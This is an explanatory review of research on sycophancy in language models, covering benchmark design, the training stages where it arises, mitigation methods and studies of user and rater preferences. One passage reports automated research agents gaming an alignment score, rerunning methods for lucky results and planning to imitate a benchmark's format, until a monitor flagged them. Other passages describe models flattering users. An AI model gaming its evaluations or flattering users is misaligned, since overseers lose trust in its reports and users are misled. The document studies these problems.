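Gupta and colleagues used SycEval, the benchmark with four strengths of objection, to test whether wording affects all models in the same way, and found that it does not. A change in wording can therefore change the models' ranking as well as their scores, which makes these studies harder to reconcile.

SycEval includes an instruction to reply concisely so that a program can grade the answer. Gupta and colleagues moved a similar format instruction from the user's objection to the original question, without changing the items or the fabricated arguments. On 36 multiple-choice questions that both models answered correctly unaided, the move raised caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, shifting the gap between them by nearly 27 points. The two versions of the instruction differed slightly in wording, which weakens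 the result a little. The effect was smaller in free-form answers, where the wording stayed identical. Caving fell by 5.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B and did not change in Qwen3-4B.

Whether the user names an alternative answer matters more than when the user objects. SycEval compares objections made before and after the model answers, and attributes the difference in sycophancy to timing. But at the two weakest levels of objection, only the early objection names a specific answer. When Gupta and colleagues added a named answer to the late objection, the models agreed with the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. With a named answer in both objections, the timing effect reversed in three of five comparisons. On multiple-choice questions, naming an answer raised agreement by 48.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.1 for Qwen3-4B, so a benchmark that names answers will make the Llama model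 look much worse relative to Qwen than one that does not.

Many researchers also take only a model's single most likely answer to each question, so a model that would cave on one attempt in five appears never to cave. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by sampling twenty answers per question.

This makes very low scores hard to compare. In the medical study, the plain hint gave 0.03 for GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2, 0.04 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 0.00 for GPT-OSS-120b. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it gives the step from 0.03 to 0.04 as much weight as a step from 0.3 to 0.5 elsewhere in the list. Once most current models score near zero on a test, their ranking is largely noise, and the test's correlation with capability will drift towards zero whether or not sycophancy in general depends on capability. A harder version of the same test, such as the expert hint, may separate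 the models again.

### Small panels and mismatched benchmarks

The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of prompt. The correlation that went from −0.64 to +0.02 as Wang and colleagues added models was between two safety scores, resistance to harmful tasks and correct labelling of harmless records, so it doesn't directly measure a link to capability. But the correlation between MMLU results and the labelling of harmless records also weakened, from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across twenty. With only the first nine, the labelling score would have looked like a capability test.

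Small panels produce such results by chance. Two unrelated rankings of seven models correlate at 0.5 or more, in either direction, about a quarter of the time, which matches the rate that Wang and colleagues found in random subsets. Eighteen models were still too few for a stable answer, since leaving out one developer at a time moved the correlation from +0.02 to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39. Chance would almost never produce −0.668 among 26 independent models, so it is a less likely explanation for the result from Ren and colleagues. The reasons to doubt that result are the overlap between families and the age of the models.

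Wang and colleagues also show that a model can score well without behaving well. On R-Judge, the source of those harmless records, a program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.690 on the headline metric, higher than five of 21 real models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, but it had the best score of eighteen models on AgentHarm. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes and gives no separate credit for refusing, so a weak model can look safe because it fails at the task.

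Sycophancy tests have the same weakness. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on tests of false pushback, but it would also reject corrections from users who were right. To catch this, SycEval counts progressive changes, from a wrong answer to a right one, but a single caving rate leaves them out.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied more broadly whether different tests of the same property agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as bias or refusal, and compared how they rank the models. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in a similar order and agree with each other more than with a reasoning benchmark.

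Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly with one another. Ability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since those for different concepts correlated about as strongly as those for the same concept. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that a single component captures most of the variance in ability scores. Some benchmarks correlated more strongly when they shared a design, such as multiple-choice scoring, than when they shared a concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had found a capability correlation of 76.8% on BBQ's unambiguous questions and −37.3% on its ambiguous ones.

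Weak agreement between benchmarks does not prove that any of them is bad. Desai and colleagues allow that bias may be several different things, and the same is probably true of sycophancy. Their study excluded multi-turn tests, including those in which a user objects after the model has answered. The weak agreement it found is still a good reason not to apply the −66.8% from questions of opinion to those tests. That figure should not be applied to social sycophancy either, because none of these studies compares social sycophancy across models by capability.

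### What a ranking of models is good for

The cleanest comparison for predicting which problems will persist as models scale is between models of different sizes from one family, trained with the same recipe, such as Qwen 3. A claim about models in general requires many families and a confidence interval that resamples whole families, as Desai and colleagues calculate, so that eight versions of Qwen are not counted as eight independent observations. It also helps to report the rates alongside the correlation, try more than one wording, and count the cases where a model was right to change its answer.

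Greater capability has not reliably reduced sycophancy. Among models from 2023 and 2024, the more capable ones tended to be more sycophantic on questions of opinion. On medical questions, larger Qwen models gave in less to a plain hint, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the user claimed to be an expert.

Whether sycophancy counts as "decorrelated" from capability therefore depends on the test, the prompt and the set of models. A company that wanted to present scale as progress could train a larger Qwen-style model, test it with the plain medical hint, and truthfully advertise a fall in sycophancy, while a rival using the expert hint could report no improvement. Neither comparison would show how deliberately reducing sycophancy affects a model's abilities.

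## Training experiments: which methods change sycophancy, and what they do to capability

Training experiments compare copies of a model that differ by one stage or one change in training, so they can show what a developer would lose by making the model less sycophantic. Some also trace where sycophancy comes from, which matters because a developer who blames the wrong stage will probably try to fix the wrong thing.

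### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues, at Yale and Duke, tested the usual explanation for sycophancy, that models learn it during preference training because raters like agreement. They used three small open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage, and ran their three benchmarks on every copy. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers, so lower is better.

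| Test | Model | Pre-training only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
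| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the fine-tuned copy's score was at least 92% of the model's score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four rows, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. The 92% slightly overstates how close the scores were, because a neutral model would score 50% on the opinion test. If we count only the excess over 50%, fine-tuned Tülu 3's score was 83% of its score after preference training.

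After supervised fine-tuning, models dropped correct answers less often than their pre-trained versions did, but they agreed with opinions more and validated users much more. Some of the rise in social sycophancy may come from the model learning to converse, since a model that only continues documents is unlikely to comfort anyone. SmolLM3 also had an intermediate stage, not shown in the table, after which it dropped correct answers only 24.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning then more than doubled that rate.

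The largest late increase came from OLMo 3's final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, which raised agreement with opinions by 11.7 points. The same kind of training added only 1.5 points in Tülu 3. Developers use this training to improve reasoning, so the OLMo 3 result shows that training aimed at capability can make a model more sycophantic, even when no rater is rewarding agreement at that stage.

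### Tracing the habit to the training data

Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause in the data. Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers took 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and offers options A and B, and recorded the activations when the answer was the letter that agreed with the user and when it was the other letter. Only the answer letter differed, so the average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, v, that separates agreeing from disagreeing.

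The researchers tested whether the models use this direction by adding it to the activations while each model answered 20 new prompts about misguided beliefs. A judge model scored the replies for sycophancy out of 100. The score rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for OLMo 3, well within the margin of error.

The researchers ran samples of the training data through each finished model and scored every text as

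s = (ā − μ) · v

where ā is the text's average activation and μ is the average over all the sampled data. A positive score means that the text lies further than average in the agreeing direction. Fine-tuning data and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3 (+0.025 each). Preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 (+0.066 against +0.052) and lower in Tülu 3 (+0.001 against +0.014). But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all fine-tuning sets.

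This is weaker evidence than the benchmark results. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is suggestive and does not prove that a dataset caused anything. They derive the direction from single letters in multiple-choice answers but apply it to averages over whole documents. The top datasets contain many descriptions of named people and words like "pleased" and "glad", so the score may partly measure a cheerful tone.

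Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the stages, because in preference training a model learns from the difference between a chosen answer and a rejected one. In all three families, the chosen answers were further along the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. Preference training in these recipes therefore pushes towards sycophancy, though its effect on the benchmarks was small and inconsistent.

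Raters may also have had an influence that this method cannot detect. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. If those models learned from raters to agree with users and passed this on in their answers, sycophancy would appear to start at fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues could not test this because the commercial models' training methods are secret.

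### Deferring to a claim and caving in conversation

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five families and found two habits with different origins. They asked multiple-choice questions and measured the probability the model gave each option, which let them separate how strongly a user's claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its initial answer.

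The gap is the model's initial lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and the probability of the answer the user will suggest. The push is how much the suggestion reduces the gap. Suppose one model initially gives its own answer 80% and the suggested one 10%, a gap of about 2.1, and another gives them 50% and 25%, a gap of about 0.7. A push of 1.5 changes the second model's answer but not the first's, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

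Post-training made the gap between a model's top answer and its second choice two to twenty times larger, while accuracy mostly changed by a few points. A released model may therefore change its answer less often than its base version, even if it gives the user's claim no less weight. It will also resist correction more when it is wrong. A developer could achieve a low caving rate just by making a model more confident.

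When the prompt included a claim before the question, every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept this order. A sentence that only mentioned an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between 50% and 100% of the professor's effect on the model.

By contrast, when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base. Naming an alternative answer had a stronger effect. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is X" on 12–52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came after they had answered. Several gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as uncertain ones. Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception, which suggests that post-training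 can make a model respond to doubt without making it give in easily.

The two studies agree that caving is present by the end of supervised fine-tuning and that preference training can increase or reduce it. Both found that it fell during preference training in Tülu 3 and rose in the OLMo family, although they used different generations of OLMo. They disagree about base models, which dropped correct answers 59–78% of the time in Yang and colleagues' test, SycEval. SycEval escalates its objections and uses a judge model to grade free-form replies, whereas Yao and colleagues used one bare objection and scored a single-letter answer. Both studies' main experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so neither shows where caving arises in the largest commercial models.

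### Counter-examples, attention heads and neurons

An early fix came from *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Wei, Huang and colleagues generated questions where the user's opinion was unrelated to the right answer, and fine-tuned models to answer correctly regardless. They kept only questions the model could already answer, because training on the others would teach it to state things it had no grounds for.

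*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) introduced pinpoint tuning, which changes less of the model. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Pinpoint tuning looks for the heads that most affect sycophancy and trains only those. It freezes the rest of the model in the hope of protecting its other abilities.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, take this idea further by fine-tuning only about 3% of the neurons in one part of the model. To choose these neurons, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations so that only a few entries are active at a time, which makes each entry easier to interpret. They train a simple classifier to recognise sycophantic replies from these entries, then trace its largest weights back to individual neurons. During fine-tuning, an extra term in the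 training objective penalises drift from the model's original outputs.

The team, from Algoverse and several other organisations, compared all three methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two small open models from Google. The table shows how often each model picked the answer that agreed with the user; 50% is neutral.

| Model and method | Questions on language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
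| 2B, untrained | 91.3% | 50.2% | 90.4% |
| 2B, counter-examples | 49.3% | 49.1% | 79.7% |
| 2B, pinpoint tuning | 89.8% | 50.1% | 90.4% |
| 2B, neuron editing | 50.0% | 79.6% | 50.2% |
| 9B, untrained | 98.6% | 74.2% | 98.7% |
| 9B, counter-examples | 98.6% | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| 9B, pinpoint tuning | 98.7% | 74.0% | 99.3% |
| 9B, neuron editing | 83.4% | 86.1% | 60.8% |

O'Brien and colleagues write that their method reduces sycophancy on all three sets of questions, but the political scores got much worse in both models. Their reruns of older methods also do not fairly test the original versions. For instance, the data for pinpoint tuning came from factual questions, so its failure may only mean that training a model to hold firm on facts does not change how it handles opinions.

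They say they aim to reduce sycophancy without harming general capability, but they report no general capability benchmark. This matters because a model too damaged to understand the question would also score about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues warn that training only a few neurons can easily make a model forget what it knew.

### Consistency training

The best evidence on side effects comes from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper. The team observed that a model often answers correctly until the user mentions a preference, so its own answers can serve as training data. They ask the model a question with no stated preference and save the answer. Then they add a line such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong, and train the model to give the saved answer anyway.

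They also tried matching activations instead of answers. They penalise the squared difference between the model's activations on the altered prompt and the original model's activations on the plain one, averaged over layers and over the text that both prompts share at the end. A preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, without any training, suggested this could work: copying in the plain prompt's activations while the model read the altered prompt raised its rate of avoiding the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%.

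The comparison methods were direct preference optimisation, with the plain answer as the preferred one, and ordinary fine-tuning on old answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. Each cell below gives two percentages, first the rate of avoiding the user's wrong answer, then accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions. Higher is better for both.

| Model | Untrained | Matching answers | Matching activations | Preference optimisation | Old GPT-3.5 answers |
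|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

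On the four Gemma models, matching answers raised sycophancy avoidance by 10 to 13 points and MMLU accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The 95% interval around each score is about one point either way, so the gains in avoidance are too large to be noise, while the changes in accuracy are small. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already much less sycophantic, the method raised avoidance by 3.2 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points.

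The side effects depended on the method and the model. Training on old GPT-3.5 answers lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points and made it more sycophantic. Preference optimisation was the best method for the smallest model and the worst for Gemini.

The small accuracy gains don't show that consistency training improves capability in general. The training data and the test both consisted largely of multiple-choice questions, so the models may just have become better at the format. Irpan and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that learning to ignore irrelevant remarks may help a model focus. A control model trained on plain multiple-choice questions could have separated these explanations, but the only control was the untrained model. The researchers also chose each method's learning rate using a score that combined avoidance with MMLU accuracy, which favours settings that do little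 damage to accuracy.

Their sycophancy measure also counts the times a model picks the user's wrong option by accident. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares four consistency methods on five models. It corrects for these accidental matches by subtracting how often the model picks that option when the user suggests nothing, and it uses accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions as its capability check.

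Consistency training may also teach models unwanted behavior. Irpan and colleagues trained and tested with wrong suggestions and did not report whether the models still accepted correct ones. They note that a model might learn to ignore too much. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that it could make a model consistently unsafe. To guard against this in their jailbreak experiments, they kept only prompts that the model handled safely in their plain form.

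The jailbreak experiments also show that MMLU can miss a loss of helpfulness. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. After training to resist them by matching answers, Gemma 3 27B scored 82.7% on MMLU, slightly above the untrained model's 81.4%. But on one set of harmless requests that merely look suspicious, the share it answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4%. For Gemini, the share fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The sycophancy training may not have had this effect, but knowledge scores alone would not reveal it if it did.

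Irpan and colleagues suggest that matching answers would be easier to use in production. They ran it on a commercial model but do not report that Google has used it in any released version.

### Steering with persona vectors

Developers can also change a model's activations without retraining it, as Yang and colleagues did in their check. Subtracting their direction from the activations lowered the judge's sycophancy score by 5 to 11 points out of 100, but only OLMo 3's drop was clearly larger than the noise. The judge's coherence scores changed by at most 3 points. The test used only 20 prompts per model, so it is weak evidence about general ability.

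*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues working with Anthropic, introduces a related technique. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the technique automatically finds the direction that corresponds to a trait described in ordinary language. A developer can subtract the direction while the model runs, or monitor it to see whether the trait is growing.

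Developers can also add the direction during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. When the training data would otherwise push a model towards flattery, adding the direction is meant to remove the pressure to learn to flatter. This prevents the habit from forming instead of correcting it later, so it is a natural response to the finding that much of the problem comes from fine-tuning data.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tests whether steering a model towards a general role, such as a sceptic or a judge, reduces sycophancy as much as using a direction made specifically for sycophancy. The best role direction achieved 68% of the purpose-built direction's reduction on a Gemma model and 98% on a Qwen model. The sceptic and judge directions introduced no errors on 16 factual questions, but their effect on general capability remains untested.

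### Automated researchers and the capability gate

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, used Claude Opus 4.8 to power their automated researchers. For sycophancy, one of the ten failures they studied, the agents trained Qwen3.5-2B. The score combined two tests on answers and feedback with one built from the Reddit disputes in ELEPHANT. A separate benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether a fix carried over to user questions containing false assumptions.

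A method's score is the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closes. For example, a method that raises a model from 40% to 55% closes a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues combine the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that does not improve one test scores zero overall. This discourages agents from reducing sycophancy about opinions while leaving flattery unchanged.

Sycophancy improved but remained far from solved. In two comparisons that tested parts of the system, the complete version closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap, though each figure comes from a single run. The best method for deception closed 82%, but on a different model. The leading sycophancy method also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark.

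Nearly all of the agents' sycophancy methods (98%) trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which Chen and colleagues trace to the 2023 counter-examples. One proposal trained the model to prefer keeping its first answer when a user objected. The abridged description does not include a check that the first answer was right. Such training could make a model stubborn. If it raised confidence on all answers, Yao and colleagues' gap would grow while the push stayed the same.

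A method failed the capability check only if its 95% interval on at least one of three benchmarks fell entirely below the original model's. The benchmarks were 300 MMLU questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests instruction-following. These samples are too small to detect modest losses. If a model gets 70% of 200 questions right, its interval extends about 6.4 points in each direction, so a trained copy can lose almost 13 points before the two intervals separate. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check detects only losses above roughly 11 to 13 points, and state that it rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

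Instruction-following fell the most. IFEval scores dropped with the reported method in all ten main runs, including the sycophancy run, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five others. MMLU scores were flat or higher in eight of the ten. A larger sample would have shown whether the smaller drops were real, as would a paired analysis, which counts the questions that one copy of the model gets right and the other gets wrong.

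The gate also affected what the agents did. One agent working on sycophancy added a note to the shared library describing how mixing more ordinary prompts into training could "buy back capability margin". The agent was trying to limit the damage from an alignment fix, not to increase capability. But it aimed only to stay above the threshold, so a method that caused a fairly large loss could still pass.

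The agents also sometimes tried to game the alignment score. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. Most of these were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. One agent planned to imitate the sycophancy benchmark's format and defend the format as a generic pattern. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures together, against 72% for the released model. That attempt used about 2,400 training examples. Chen and colleagues also rejected data that made the model refuse more harmless requests, a check that is closer to a test of usefulness than MMLU is. But the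 combined score does not show the effect on sycophancy alone, and they do not report that Anthropic used the resulting model or its training data in a product.

### Whether a fix can leave capability unchanged

| Method | Change in sycophancy | Change in capability | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-examples, rerun by O'Brien and colleagues | Large falls on two of three opinion sets for Gemma 2 2B, none for 9B | No benchmark reported | General ability, conversations |
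| Pinpoint tuning, same rerun | Within 1.5 points on every opinion set | No benchmark reported | General ability, conversations |
| Neuron editing, O'Brien and colleagues | Better on two opinion sets, worse on politics | No benchmark reported | General ability, conversations |
| Matching answers, Irpan and colleagues | Avoids the user's wrong answer 3 to 13 points more often | MMLU −1.2 to +1.8 points | Correct suggestions, social sycophancy |
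| Matching activations, Irpan and colleagues | 1 to 15 points more often | MMLU −2.5 to +1.9 points | Correct suggestions, social sycophancy |
| General role vectors, *Playing Devil's Advocate* | 68% and 98% of a purpose-built vector's effect | No new errors on 16 facts for two roles | General ability |
| Automated researchers, Chen and colleagues | 23% and 29% of the gap closed in two single runs | Passed a gate that misses losses below about 11 points; IFEval fell | Other abilities, such as coding |

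Some methods reduce one kind of sycophancy and leave scores on a broad knowledge test almost unchanged. Matching answers did this on four open models, with enough questions to rule out a large loss on MMLU. The evidence is thinner for social sycophancy, because the only method here that targeted it had to pass a much looser check, and the model's instruction-following score fell. A careful developer could probably reduce sycophancy with little loss of capability, but these studies haven't shown that there is no loss across the range of things people use models for.

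None of these experiments measured usefulness by ratings, return visits or payment. IFEval and tests of harmless requests measure whether a model does as users ask, which is part of what users want. They cannot show whether someone who wanted reassurance about a quarrel with his sister would return to a model that told him he was in the wrong.

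## Experiments on users and raters: does the market reward less sycophancy?

Competition might reduce sycophancy without help from alignment researchers if customers prefer less sycophantic models, but it might preserve or worsen sycophancy if they prefer flattery. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to more and less sycophantic assistants, and by studying the choices of people who rate answers for AI training.

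### People liked being told they were right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) begins by measuring how often 11 models affirm what a user has done or plans to do. It uses 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing bad conduct, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

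On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be in percentage points, because it is the average of the gaps for the three sets (48 for advice, 51 for Reddit posts and 47 for bad conduct). A proportional increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero by construction. People affirmed the user in 39% of ordinary requests for advice, so the models' rate there would be about 87%.

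Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments (with analysis plans recorded in advance) on 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where GPT-4o had sided with a poster whom Reddit users had blamed, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the poster's conduct. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and the other whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, live experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight turns.

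The table shows how much sycophancy changed the average answer, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Written disputes, tone varied (804 people) | Written disputes, source varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
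| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They were about 13% more inclined to use the model again. Across the experiments, sycophancy raised rated quality by 9–15% and trust by 6–9%. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

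Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy and that market forces alone are unlikely to fix it. The evidence for harm to users' judgement is good, but the evidence about the market is less direct. All the participants were in the United States, each had a single session, and they reported on a questionnaire whether they intended to use the model again. People who say they will return may not, especially if they have to pay.

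Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that sided with the user to one that disapproved of the user's conduct. They had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. A company fixing sycophancy would probably want a less harsh model than their critical one, so the commercial cost of a fix could be smaller than these results suggest.

### Less agreement cost approval, but more agreement gained none

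*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) added a comparison that a company would want to see, between GPT-5.4-mini with no instructions and versions told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, while staying respectful. The study had 200 people discuss social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the four versions.

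On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary model on any of these. Users seem to penalise a developer for removing ordinary agreeableness but not reward one for adding more. The ordinary model may have been agreeable enough already, since it took the user's side on 71.7% to 79.9% of opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral.

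The study also shows that models with similar capability can differ in usefulness. The objective version scored 53.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the ordinary version scored 54.3%. But when a simulated user repeatedly pressed them to accept a falsehood, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary one. A developer could make the model much more reliable under pressure, barely change its knowledge score, and see its approval ratings fall.

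Naveed and Fain changed agreement and tone together, so users may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. If so, a developer could fix sycophancy without losing approval by teaching the model to disagree more gracefully. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately and found that warmth did not significantly change how much more people liked sycophantic replies or wanted to return to them. A warm tone did reduce the extra trust people placed in the sycophantic adviser's integrity, though the result was borderline.

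Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one, using a second model call to strip out affirming language. People still preferred the sycophantic model. In one experiment, 500 people had short chats about a personal problem with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic model got 54.6% of the choices, against the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

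That leaves 227 people who preferred one of the less sycophantic models. A company could offer both kinds, but users would choose the sycophantic one, perhaps when they most need another opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore doubt that offering a choice of styles would solve the problem.

### What raters reward

Developers also learn what people want from preference data, the pairs of answers that raters or users have compared. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from data that Anthropic had used to train its models to be helpful. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted

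P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters appear to give a feature, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. If the answers differ on one feature with α = 0.24, for example, raters prefer the one that has it 56% of the time.

No single feature moved the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs raised that probability and was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness raised it too.

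Sharma and colleagues also asked crowd workers to choose between a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. The workers usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their mistakes show that persuasive writing can mislead raters, not that people enjoy agreement. A company could reduce this part of the problem by hiring better-informed raters, even if its customers' tastes stayed the same.

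Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, written mostly at Meta, asked whether raters reward agreement when it is wrong to agree. If a user says that Paris is in France, preferring an answer that agrees is not a sign of sycophancy. So the researchers labelled users' claims with categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and had a language model score each answer's agreeableness from 0 to 6. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of test examples.

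The measure was the gap between how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and how often it was the less agreeable one. In Anthropic's data, for example, the gap was 10.6 points (35.5% of pairs versus 24.9%).

| Claims in the user's message | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
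| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues read this as evidence against the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter, since much of the preference for agreement appears where agreeing is right. But Chatbot Arena is the most like a market of the three, because its users vote on answers to their own questions. There, the preference was strongest when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The +23.4 figure for those cases may rest on little more than 100 pairs, the minimum for reporting a result. The two answers in a pair also usually came from different models, so the preferred one may have had other merits.

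The gap was much smaller in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries to study diverse values. The setting in which people judge seems to matter as much as how much they like agreement. A company that trains on quick votes from its own users may get a more sycophantic model than one that asks a broad panel to judge carefully.

### How agreement enters without a rater asking for it

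In training, developers increasingly replace human raters with a language model that judges answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether ordinary product values in the rubric could increase sycophancy. They picked 20 values likely to have this effect, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write rubrics for them without mentioning sycophancy. One rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

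For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B on a rubric that emphasised it and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite. The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained to show the opposites. The difference was in the same direction in all 20 pairs, and the gap grew steadily during training.

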